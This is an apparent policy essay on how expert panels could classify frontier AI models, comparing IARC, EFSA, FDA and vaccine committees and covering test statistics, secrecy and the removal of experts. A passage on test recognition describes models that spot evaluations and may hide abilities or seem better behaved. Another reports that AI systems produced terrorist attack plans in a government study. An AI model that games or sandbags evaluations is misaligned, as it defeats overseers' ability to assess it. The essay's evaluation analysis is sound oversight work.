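The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has published its method in more detail than any AI body. Since the early 1970s it has evaluated more than 1,000 chemicals, occupations, infections and habits for whether they can cause cancer. For each review it brings together outside scientists, who follow a public rulebook called the Preamble, the current version of which dates from 2019.

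The scientists first grade three kinds of evidence separately. They call the evidence from studies of people "sufficient" if it establishes that the agent causes cancer, and "limited" if a causal link is credible but chance, bias or some other factor could explain the results. They grade animal experiments on a similar scale. Mechanistic evidence concerns how an agent might cause cancer, for example by damaging DNA, and it can be "strong", "limited" or "inadequate". The Preamble then gives rules for turning the three grades into a group:

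| Group | Evidence that normally leads to it |
|---|---|
| 1: carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in humans, or sufficient evidence in animals together with strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people |
| 2A: probably carcinogenic | At least two of: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, strong mechanistic evidence. At least one must involve exposed people or human cells or tissues |
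| 2B: possibly carcinogenic | Only one of those three |
| 3: not classifiable | Evidence that fits none of the other groups |

Experts can still override a simple reading of the table. The sweetener saccharin caused bladder tumours in rats, but IARC moved it to Group 3 in 1999 because the tumours came from a process in rat urine that does not occur in people. Group 3 also contains agents that hardly anyone has studied, so placement there does not mean an agent is safe.

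Under these rules the three grades determine the group, apart from exceptions like saccharin, so anyone who rejects the group has to say which grade is wrong. If the scientists differ significantly, the published report summarises the competing interpretations and how much support each had. It also lists the participants and the interests they declared.

An AI panel could copy this structure but not the table itself. Records of real attacks are roughly equivalent to studies of people, and tests on copied networks are roughly equivalent to animal experiments. An unreleased model has no record of real attacks, so under rules like IARC's, excellent test evidence alone would put Heron no higher than "possibly dangerous". The panel could raise the category only after people had used Heron to cause harm. An AI panel would therefore have to let tests alone justify its highest category, and explain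 how realistic those tests must be.

The AI industry has started to write its own rules for combining scores. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has proposed a scale for jailbreaks, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. A reviewer scores each jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The scores add up to a rating from low to critical, but the score for added capability limits how far the others can move the total. A jailbreak gets zero for added capability if it gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models and tools.

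This rule would have helped in the dispute over Fable 5. If Anthropic was right that many weaker models could do what Amazon's jailbreak made Fable do, the jailbreak would have scored zero on the most important measure. Officials who disagreed would have had to explain what it added. But the baseline rises as other models improve, so the same jailbreak could score two in 2026 and zero in 2028, and a rating can't be interpreted without its date. The forum is taking comments on the first version until 21 December and advises against relying on it yet. In China, the National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes a public appendix on the principles for grading AI risks.

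### Why two agencies disagreed about glyphosate

In March 2015, 17 experts meeting at IARC put glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, in Group 2A. They found limited evidence in humans, mainly from studies that linked it to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, as well as sufficient evidence in animals and strong evidence that it could damage DNA. That November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans. All but one of the national experts who took part agreed.

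The agencies asked different questions. EFSA was advising on whether to renew approval of glyphosate itself, the active ingredient. IARC also considered the commercial products farmers spray, which contain other chemicals. A study showing that a product damages DNA is evidence against glyphosate products, but may reveal little about pure glyphosate.

IARC uses only studies that anyone can read, while EFSA could also use unpublished studies that manufacturers had submitted to regulators, including several long-term animal experiments. The agencies also weighed the same mouse tumours differently. IARC gave weight to tests showing that tumours became more common as the dose rose. EFSA gave more weight to direct comparisons between treated and untreated mice, which found no significant difference, and to how often such tumours had appeared in untreated mice in earlier studies.

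Each rule about evidence had a drawback. Reuters reported in 2017 that the chair of the IARC group, Aaron Blair, had known of unpublished data from a large study of American farmers, which showed no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Blair had testified that the data would have altered IARC's analysis, but the group could not consider them. Researchers published the results in 2018. EFSA's rule let in more evidence, but outsiders could not check much of it. In 2019 the EU's General Court annulled EFSA's refusal to release parts of the manufacturers' studies.

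An AI panel can hardly follow IARC's rule, because developers and government institutes hold most of the evidence about a new model and have not published it. The panel would have to accept unpublished tests, as EFSA did, but it could list every test it used, who ran it and who paid for it. Readers could then see whether a panel had cleared Heron mainly on the developer's own results.

### Hazard and risk

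The difference between hazard and risk is often used to explain the glyphosate dispute between IARC and EFSA, but doesn't fully explain it. A hazard is something that can cause harm under some circumstances, and the risk is how likely the harm is at the exposure people actually have. IARC's groups describe hazards. Tobacco smoking and processed meat are both in Group 1 because the evidence that they cause cancer is about equally firm, although smoking kills far more people. EFSA's finding on cancer was also about hazard, even though EFSA is often said to assess risk.

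A better example of a risk finding came in May 2016, when a joint expert meeting of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet. That finding is compatible with IARC's, because residues in food may be too small to matter even if glyphosate can cause cancer at higher exposures.

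The same confusion could easily arise over Heron. Its ability to break into thirteen of twenty networks is a hazard, while the estimated 0.5% to 3% chance of a serious attack is the risk of a particular kind of release. If only the staff of fifty power companies can use Heron, the risk falls but the hazard stays the same. A body that publishes "high cyber" without saying whether it means hazard or risk will probably mislead someone. Critics will take a hazard category as proof that any release is reckless, and a developer may present a low risk under tight controls as proof that the model itself is harmless.

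### What three successes in ten attempts can show

In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. If the law put a model in the highest cyber category when it could complete this attack at least half the time, that result would not clearly show that the model fell below the threshold.

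Let s be the model's true success rate, meaning the share of attempts it would complete if the testers repeated the test indefinitely under the same conditions. If the attempts are independent, the probability of exactly k successes in ten is

C(10, k) × s^k × (1 − s)^(10 − k),

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. For s = 50%, the probability of three successes or fewer is (1 + 10 + 45 + 120) / 1,024, or about 17%. A model that met the threshold exactly would therefore do this badly about one time in six.

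For three successes in ten attempts, the exact 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. It contains all the success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If the true rate were at the lower end, the chance of three or more successes would be only 2.5%, and if it were at the upper end, the chance of three or fewer would be 2.5%. Because the range is so wide, ten attempts are too few to settle whether the model crosses the threshold.

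More attempts would narrow the interval:

| Successes | Exact 95% interval | Is 50% ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | No |
| 9 of 30 | 15% to 49% | Yes, barely |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% | Yes |

Long tests are expensive, so a body may have only ten attempts when it has to decide. It should therefore publish a rule for inconclusive results before the test. One rule would put a model in the higher category unless the whole interval is below the threshold, and the opposite rule would do so only if the whole interval is above it. Mythos Preview would be in the higher category under the first rule and outside it under the second. A legislature or minister should probably choose the rule, because it sets the presumption discussed earlier in Heron's case.

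Under the first rule, a body with a 25% threshold and a budget for ten attempts could never clear a model, because even a model that failed all ten could have a true success rate of up to 31%. A developer that could see the rule in advance would know to pay for more attempts.

Published intervals would also stop people from reading too much into small differences. Heron's thirteen networks out of twenty give an interval of 41% to 85%, and Wren's twelve give 36% to 81%, so these results don't show that Heron is better at hacking. Nguyen and colleagues complain that AI test results generally have unreported uncertainty.

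The interval covers only chance variation, not the differences between the simulated network and real ones, whose defenders might notice the attack and respond. It also applies to a single attempt, while a criminal can keep trying, as with Astra's refusals. At a success rate of 30%, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. A category definition should therefore specify how many attempts it assumes.

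### Prompts, tools, computing budget and models that recognise tests

A model's score also depends on how hard the testers try. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on one set of programming problems had ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the software people built around it to let it search files and edit code. A classification based on the lower score would have underestimated the model by a factor of about ten.

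Extra attempts have a similar effect. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues (2024) found that an open-weight model solved 15.9% of a set of real software repairs with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts at each. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed an automatic check. This would be too generous for tasks where nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, but a hacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked.

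A classifying body cannot test every prompt and tool, and attackers will invent new ones. It can publish what it gave the model and for how long, and treat the score as a minimum. Readers learn much more from "Heron broke into thirteen networks with a standard set of hacking tools and $1,000 of computing per network" than from "Heron scored 65%". If testers later spend $10,000 per network and Heron breaks into eighteen, the first result is still correct as a minimum, but anyone who took it as the limit of Heron's ability was mistaken.

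Models that recognise tests are a harder problem, and they are becoming more common, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Needham and colleagues (2025) measured this ability by showing models transcripts and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human comparison group scored 0.92.

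A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but if it does, it might hide an ability or appear better behaved than it is. Running the test more often would not help, because every run would contain the same error, and the confidence interval would narrow around the wrong value. A body could check for this by making some tests more realistic and seeing whether the scores change. It should report what it tried and what it found, including the proportion of runs in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test.

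### What a body has good reason to keep secret

Some of what outsiders need to check a classification would also help attackers, competitors or developers who want to cheat.

The danger to the public is the most serious reason for secrecy. Testers who find a prompt that makes Heron attack a power grid should not publish it. But a body can publish a lot about its methods without giving instructions for an attack. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal matters for Congress, issued a 61-page report on whether four commercial AI systems would help plan terrorist attacks. According to Mediafax's *Avertisment în SUA* (2026), all four produced plans in under 12 hours. The investigators checked the plans by consulting experts and visiting the sites. They reported that some plans contained errors, such as misplaced roads, and acknowledged that much of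 the information was already on the internet, though finding it might have taken weeks or months.

In replies included in the report, Google said the investigators had tested older models, and Anthropic said it could not verify the results. A public report on dangerous tests needs to give the exact version of each model and the date of each test, which would settle Google's point without revealing anything to a terrorist. Anthropic's point is harder to address because the company would need the actual conversations, but the investigators could show it those privately.

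Commercial secrets deserve less protection. A developer can fairly keep its model's design and its customers' data confidential, but not its model's score on a safety test, even if the score is embarrassing. The EU has moved in this direction on food. Since 2021, its food safety agency, EFSA, has had to publish the studies supporting an application early in its review, though a company can ask it to keep details such as manufacturing processes confidential.

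Secrecy also prevents gaming, which is why Hassabis wants secret tests. A body can keep its current tests secret and publish them after it retires them, together with examples of similar difficulty. To show that it did not change a secret test to suit a result, it could publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the test files, before testing starts. Nobody can recover the questions from a properly made hash, but a court that later opens the files can recompute it to check whether anyone has altered them.

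The body's files would need protection too. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an organisation with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. This is a reason to give each person only the information they need, but it has little bearing on whether the body should publish the category, the date or the vote.

### Public thresholds with classified tests

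The secret American framework for early access to models withholds much more than these reasons can justify. De Mooy wants public thresholds, which would let a developer predict, before a training run ends, whether its model would face review. She proposes screening models first by training compute or a broad measure of capability, then testing them for dangerous abilities. Every review would end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length, or a restriction under a named law. The government would give written reasons for each outcome.

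De Mooy also wants annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. She thinks secrecy should protect particular technical findings but "not the existence, duration, or outcome of the process itself". Reviewers who failed to report would have to notify Congress or an inspector general.

Export controls, her precedent for combining public limits with secret assessments, also show the main drawback of publishing limits. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of AI chips that exceeded published limits, including one on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with a slower connection that fell just below the limit. A year later the government rewrote the rule to cover the A800 as well. During that year companies knew exactly what they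 could sell, and China bought chips the government would have preferred to keep from it.

A developer could similarly train a model with slightly less compute than the threshold and improve it afterwards. De Mooy accepts this, so she treats compute as a screen and wants officials to be able to update the criteria. A secret threshold would be harder to game, but honest developers could not plan for it, and they would probably learn roughly where it was after a few reviews. Public thresholds that officials often revise seem better than secret ones.

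Public thresholds do not help developers much if the test itself is secret. "Breaks into more than a quarter of the test networks" is a clear definition, but a developer that has never seen such a network cannot predict the result. The published examples of retired tests would partly solve this, because a developer could try its model on them and would know that one scoring 60% would probably cross the threshold.

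The US government's CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In August, members of Congress started asking why. Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, and critics worry that findings could be softened to suit the industry. The article contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. The comparison is fair for results such as whether a model's safeguards worked, but not for tests of hacking ability, because publishing those results could help attackers, while crash data don't help anyone cause a crash.

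### The open-meeting rules for American advisers

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 already requires most groups of outside experts who advise the US government, including the FDA's committees and CASAC, to work openly. An agency must announce meetings in advance and normally let the public attend and submit statements. The committee must keep detailed minutes of who attended, what they discussed and what they concluded, and the public can read its reports and working papers. An agency may close all or part of a meeting for reasons such as protecting classified information or trade secrets, but it must give its reasons in writing, and the committee must then publish a summary of its work at least once a year.

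Because the FDA's committee met in public, people learned that none of its members had voted for aducanumab as it stood. If the meeting had been secret, the FDA could have approved the drug without outsiders knowing how isolated its view was.

The Act has gaps that matter for AI. It does not cover groups made up entirely of federal officials, so the agencies that test models under Executive Order 14409 can meet in private. Subcommittees that report only to a parent committee can generally do so too, which lets a committee deliberate in private and then hold a short public meeting to confirm the result. The Act also has no rules on how experts should combine evidence or express uncertainty, so a committee could comply fully without explaining how it reached its conclusion.

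Openness can make experts less frank, since a member may hesitate to admit doubt in front of journalists or a future employer. The Bank of England therefore publishes the votes and minutes of its Monetary Policy Committee with each decision, but releases transcripts of the policy meetings only after eight years. An AI panel could publish its votes and reasons immediately and its full discussions later, when the model is obsolete and most of the members have moved on.

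### Outside assessors and published criteria for access

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, proposes two changes to the executive order's scheme. Under the order, the Director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch errors. Liu's first proposal is for the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from the federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure buildings and staff with experience in AI and cybersecurity. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

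The centres do not depend on developers for money, which is an advantage over commercial auditors. At a California hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, described auditors as being "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports. But the centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They might be slower to tell the NSA that its test is poor than to tell a developer that its model is dangerous. Publishing a summary of each assessment would make that reluctance easier to notice. As another remedy, an expert panel that advised California's governor suggests that officials assign evaluations to auditors. In any case, a public record should show who chose the assessor and who paid.

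Liu's second proposal is for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who receive new models early. The criteria would describe the function an organisation performs, so a company that runs a water system could see whether it qualified. This is easier to support, because a list of eligible functions contains no dangerous detail. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations that already have access under unpublished criteria. A hospital left off the list can't show that officials made a mistake if it doesn't know the criteria.

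### The November 2026 hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American policy paper from November 2026, proposes a public scale of hazard levels for AI models, each with its own required safeguards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale together within six months. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents. Federal examiners stationed inside the leading companies would check whether each model's safeguards matched its hazard level.

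The paper takes the idea from nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. For nuclear facilities, the Energy Department publishes a table of radioactive materials with the quantity of each that puts a facility in a given category, so an inspector can weigh the plutonium and look up the category. There is no such direct measure of a model's ability to help a terrorist. The AI levels would depend on tests with all the uncertainties of the 3-in-10 result, and a scale that ignored those uncertainties would look more exact than it was.

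Biosafety levels are probably the better guide. They describe the precautions a laboratory takes, from handwashing at level 1 to sealed suits or cabinets at level 4. Scientists may need different levels for the same microbe, depending on how much of it they have and what they do with it. An AI scale could likewise set stricter safeguards for a model that acts by itself on the internet than for the same model answering questions on an isolated computer. This would keep the hazard of the model separate from the risk of a particular use.

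Linking every level to safeguards is the proposal's main strength. Readers of IARC's groups have to work out for themselves what to do, which is one reason people misunderstand the groups. The link also means the agencies would make value judgements, because the safeguards at each level imply how much remaining risk is acceptable. Under the proposal, the agencies would publish the levels but would not have to publish the evidence behind a particular model's level, the disagreements among officials or the conditions for changing it. Intelligence agencies would help to write the scale, so a law would have to require these disclosures explicitly. The paper is unsigned, so readers cannot check its authors' interests, and any classifying body should have to disclose such interests.

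### A model classification record

A classifying body could put the essentials on one page, with a restricted part for the developer, the regulator, the courts and a few reviewers with security clearance. The developer would see everything about its own model except the live test questions and intelligence sources. For Heron, the record might look like this:

| Item | Public part | Restricted part |
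|---|---|---|
| Finding | Heron 1.0 is in the "high cyber" category. Final finding, with date | None |
| Definition | Breaks into more than 25% of the standard test networks without human help. This describes hazard, not risk | Design of the current test networks |
| Evidence | Twenty tests by the public institute, six by the developer, no incident reports | Full test logs and any secret intelligence |
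| Conditions | One attempt per network, standard hacking tools, $1,000 of computing for each | Prompts and attack methods that worked |
| Result | 13 of 20 networks. 95% interval: 41% to 85% | Results for each network |
| Recognition of tests | Heron mentioned a possible test in 4 of 20 runs. Scores did not clearly change in more realistic tests | Transcripts of those runs |
| Combination rule | The institute's tests decide. The developer's tests can raise the category but not lower it | None |
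| Risk estimate | 0.5% to 3% for a serious attack after general release, with the main assumptions | Likely attackers and targets |
| Vote | Seven for, two against. The minority thought the copied networks easier to break into than real ones | Technical details of the dissent |
| Interests | One member used to work for the developer and did not vote. Public money paid for the institute's tests | Personal financial details |
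| Revision | New tests after any further training, new tools, a tenfold larger computing budget or a serious incident | Warning signs that would help someone to avoid detection |

How firm the finding is depends on the 25% threshold in the definition. The whole interval is above 25%, so chance variation in the test results does not put the category in doubt. With a threshold of 50%, results from the same thirteen networks would have been inconclusive, and the panel would have had to state in the record which presumption it applied. The record contains no recommendation on release, because someone else must set the acceptable level of risk.

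An outside reviewer with access to both parts should sign a statement that the public part is a fair summary. Each restricted entry should have a date by which the body must publish it or explain in writing why it is still dangerous. Details of a software flaw may be harmless a few months after the vendor has fixed it, while instructions for making a pathogen may have to stay secret indefinitely.

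## Appointing, protecting and removing the experts

A published record would show that seven members of Heron's panel voted for the "high cyber" category and two against, but not how they were appointed. A minister who can pick sympathetic experts or dismiss unsympathetic ones seldom needs to overrule the panel. The rules on appointment, money and removal can therefore matter more than the legal force of the panel's advice.

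### Rules for the EU panel and the US vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, on who should receive which vaccines. Like the EU's scientific panel, it consists of part-time outside experts whom the government selects. The table compares ACIP's rules before June 2025, when the Health Secretary replaced its members, with the EU panel's rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).

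| | EU scientific panel | US vaccine committee |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The AI Act requires it | A charter that the Health Secretary renews, though several laws refer to the committee |
| Appointment | By the Commission, after a public call | By the Health Secretary, after nominations |
| Term | Two years, renewable | Up to four years, staggered |
| Removal | For a breach of the rules on independence, interests or confidentiality | At the Health Secretary's discretion |
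| Secretariat | The AI Office and the Commission's research centre | The CDC |
| Ties to industry | No job with an AI provider during the term, and no contract that could affect independence | No job with a vaccine manufacturer |
| Disclosure | Public declarations, which also cover close family | Financial reports to ethics officials, and conflicts declared at meetings |

Disagreeing with the Commission is not a ground for dismissal from the EU panel, so a member dismissed for it could plausibly claim the dismissal was unlawful. But the Commission can remove a critic less visibly by declining to renew their term after two years, and the regulation sets no criteria for refusing renewal. The Commission also pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who prepared an alert about Wren on their own initiative would work unpaid. They would then have to persuade a majority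 of the panel, which means 31 people if all 60 seats are full.

The panel's members recommend their own chair, and they nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, according to the European Commission. But the secretariat, which the AI Office helps to run, has to agree to the panel's rules of procedure. At the panel's meeting on 23 November 2026, members could suggest topics for future work "for discussion with the AI Office", according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel has also contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about loss-of-control incidents. Working this closely with the Office gives the experts influence while it wants their help. If it no longer did, they would have no staff or budget of their own.

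A single longer term would remove the worry about renewal. Five years would probably suit an AI panel, with a fifth of the members leaving each year so that no government could choose everyone at once. But a specialist's knowledge of frontier models may be out of date well before the fifth year.

### The dismissal of David Nutt

In October 2009, a research centre at King's College London published a lecture by David Nutt, the psychopharmacologist who chaired Britain's drugs council. Nutt argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy, and criticised the government for moving cannabis to a stricter class. The Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him on 30 October. Johnson said Nutt could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy, and had confused the public about the difference between scientific advice and policy.

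This reason has some merit, because Nutt had spoken both about how drugs rank by harm, which is largely a scientific question, and about the right penalty for possession, which is a political choice. But he was an unpaid academic giving a lecture in his own field, and the council's advice on cannabis was already public. If advisers may not repeat published advice after a minister rejects it, the minister can end their part in the public debate by rejecting the advice.

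Five other members resigned within two weeks. The resignations mattered legally because the Misuse of Drugs Act then required the council to include people with experience in particular fields, such as pharmacy, chemistry and veterinary medicine. When the council's vet, Polly Taylor, resigned in March 2010, the government was preparing to ban the drug mephedrone, and people questioned whether an incomplete council could give valid advice. Parliament removed this requirement in 2011, which gave ministers more flexibility and took away most of the legal leverage that members had gained from being able to resign.

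The government also published its *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government* in March 2010. Advisers may discuss their advice publicly, even when it conflicts with policy, if they make clear in what capacity they are speaking. A minister inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet its chair first. But under the principles, neither side should "undermine mutual trust", and a future Home Secretary could use that phrase to justify a dismissal much like Nutt's.

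Johnson still had to consult the council after Nutt had gone because the Act protected its existence and its right to be heard, but the Act did not protect the chair from removal. A better rule for an AI panel would list the grounds for removal, require written reasons and let someone other than the minister decide whether those grounds have been met.

### The replacement of the US vaccine committee

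On 9 June 2025 the US Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). He said a "clean sweep" was needed to restore public confidence, and accused the committee of persistent conflicts of interest. His department said that without the dismissals, the administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028. Staggered terms are meant to prevent a new administration from quickly appointing a majority, but they can't do this if one official can end every member's term early.

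The accusation about conflicts of interest would have been much stronger 25 years earlier. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2025 that the share of ACIP members declaring a conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. If a few members had disqualifying interests, Kennedy could have removed only them.

He named eight replacements within two days, one of whom withdrew before the first meeting, and added others later. The new committee soon changed its predecessors' advice:

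- In June 2025 it recommended against flu vaccines that contain thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative.
- In September it stopped recommending a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox for children under four, and made Covid-19 vaccination a matter of individual choice.
- In December it voted 8 to 3 to end the recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine. If the mother tests negative, parents and doctors would decide.

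ACIP's recommendations become official only when the CDC adopts them, which might have been a safeguard. But the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, lost her job in August 2025, less than a month after taking office. She told the Senate that Kennedy had demanded she approve the committee's recommendations in advance, which he denied. In January 2026 the CDC went further than the committee. Without an ACIP vote, it cut from 17 to 11 the number of diseases against which it recommended vaccinating all children.

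The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. In March 2026, nine months after the dismissals, a federal judge in Boston, Brian Murphy, found that the new appointments probably violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires a fairly balanced membership. He suspended most of the appointments, the new committee's votes and the January changes. The order was interim and did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members. A general law about advisory committees gave outsiders a way to challenge the replacements.

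Other laws had made ACIP unusually powerful. Private insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends once the CDC adopts the recommendation, and a federal programme that supplies free vaccines to children uses the committee's list. This power gave anyone who wanted to change vaccine policy more reason to seek control of the committee's seats, but the laws did not protect its members from removal. An AI law would have the same weakness if it made Heron's release depend on a panel's finding but let a minister replace the panel at will.

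### The directors of CAISI

In April 2026, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, lost its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The Associated Press writes that he was "hired and then fired", but MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that he was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

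His successor, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, left in July after three months. The administration gave no reason, but a department official told the press that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

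Working for Anthropic could have created a conflict of interest. It was also politically awkward, because the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk two months earlier. Federal ethics rules address such conflicts by generally keeping officials out of matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless the agency authorises them to take part. But a director who stayed out of every decision on Anthropic would have missed the Fable 5 dispute, the centre's most important case of the year. A ten-member panel can handle a case without one member much more easily than an agency can without its head.

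No statute makes CAISI permanent, and Representative Obernolte wants Congress to change that. A statute could set qualifications for the director and require the centre to publish its findings. It could also guarantee the centre a role in federal testing, which matters because the government can bypass a body without removing anyone. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the White House left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, although it named the Commerce Department as a participant. But a statute would probably not have saved Burns's job, because of a Supreme Court decision two months after he left.

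### The President's power to remove commissioners

Since 1935, Congress had been able to create commissions whose members the President could dismiss only for a good reason. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that this protection was unconstitutional.

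The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues for penalties. Chief Justice Roberts concluded that all of this is executive power, which the Constitution gives to the President, so the President must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. He argued that voters then know whom to blame when officials use power badly. Justice Sotomayor's dissent warned that the ruling would upset agencies that Congress had designed to make decisions based on nonpartisan expertise (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The dispute resembles the one over whether ministers or experts should classify AI models, but the Court has now settled part of it for the United States.

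A federal AI commission that could license Heron, or order its developer to withdraw it, would almost certainly exercise executive power. Congress could still create one, require the Senate to confirm its members and demand technical qualifications, but the President could dismiss commissioners because of how they voted. In earlier cases the Supreme Court struck down the protection against dismissal but left the rest of the agency intact, so such a commission would probably keep all its powers without its independence. Reserving seats for both parties would not help much either. TPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) points out that the ruling effectively ends the requirement for a bipartisan FTC.

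The Court left open whether Congress can protect members of bodies that have no executive power. It cited an older case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". There would be a reasonable argument for protecting members of a panel that only tested models, estimated risks and published its findings. The argument would be weaker if the law made those findings binding, because a finding that Heron was too risky would then amount to a ban on its sale. American lawmakers may therefore have to choose between protecting the experts from removal and giving them the final decision. Even protection for a purely advisory panel is uncertain, since Justice Thomas did not join the part of the opinion that left the question open.

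The Court also suggested that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, might be an exception because it follows a tradition that began with the first national banks. On the same day, it voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, keep her job while she contests her dismissal, according to Ballotpedia. An AI commission has no such history, so a law that gave it the same independence as a central bank's interest-rate committee might work in Britain but fail in the United States.

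Securing an agency's funding partly substitutes for protecting its head from removal, but it is of little use if the head doesn't want to spend the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote in Congress, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025, the bureau's acting director, whom Trump had chosen, declined to request any new money for the next quarter.

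The ruling could also affect the staff who run the tests. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the opinion's language was unusually broad and made no exception for civil service protections. The ruling does not bind the states in the same way, because it concerns the powers of the President. California could give members of its AI commission protected terms if the state constitution allowed it, though Congress might override the commission's rules.

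### When the experts depend on developers

Even a minister with no wish to interfere would struggle to find enough specialists without ties to developers. Some ties are harder to see than a salary. Some former employees still hold shares. Academics may rely on a developer for research grants, free computing or early access to models, and a tester who offends the company may not get access to its next model. Other specialists hope to get a job at a developer.

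The shortage is not absolute. *Dva univerzitní odborníci z Ostravy budou v panelu EU pro umělou inteligenci*, a Czech news report from Metro.cz, quotes a university spokesman as saying that more than 1,000 people applied for the 60 seats on the EU panel. That figure does not show how many of them could have tested a frontier model. The panel includes people who used to work for OpenAI, such as Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton. The EU's rules allow this because they only prohibit members from working for a provider during their term. They would not have excluded Burns for his past job either.

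The UN's scientific panel on AI shows how indirect financial ties can create suspicion. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complain that the report names the panel's funders but gives no amounts or conditions, and contains no declarations of the 40 members' interests. They stress that this is not evidence of capture. In September Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, alleged that the panel has close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher who has no contract with any developer might still have a salary funded by someone who profits when a developer does. Experts should therefore have to declare who funds their employer and whether that funder has invested in AI companies.

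### Do financial ties change votes?

The best evidence comes from the committees that advise the FDA on drugs. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of them, at least one voting participant disclosed a financial conflict, but only 1% of participants were recused because of one. At the 76 meetings with votes on particular products, excluding the members with conflicts would usually have reduced support for the drug somewhat, but would not have changed the majority at any meeting.

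In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) analyzed votes by nearly 1,400 committee members from 1997 to 2011. A typical member had about a 52% chance of voting in favor of the company whose drug was under review. The chance was about 63% for members with financial ties only to that company, and about 84% for those who sat on its advisory board but not on a competitor's. Members with ties to several companies showed no such bias.

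These results are compatible. Suppose ten people vote and each has a 52% chance of supporting the drug, for an average of 5.2 votes in favour. The average rises to 5.42 if two of them have ties only to the company, and to 5.84 if those two sit on its advisory board. Shifts of that size will seldom change the majority, but they can when the panel is closely divided, which is also when the FDA most needs its advice.

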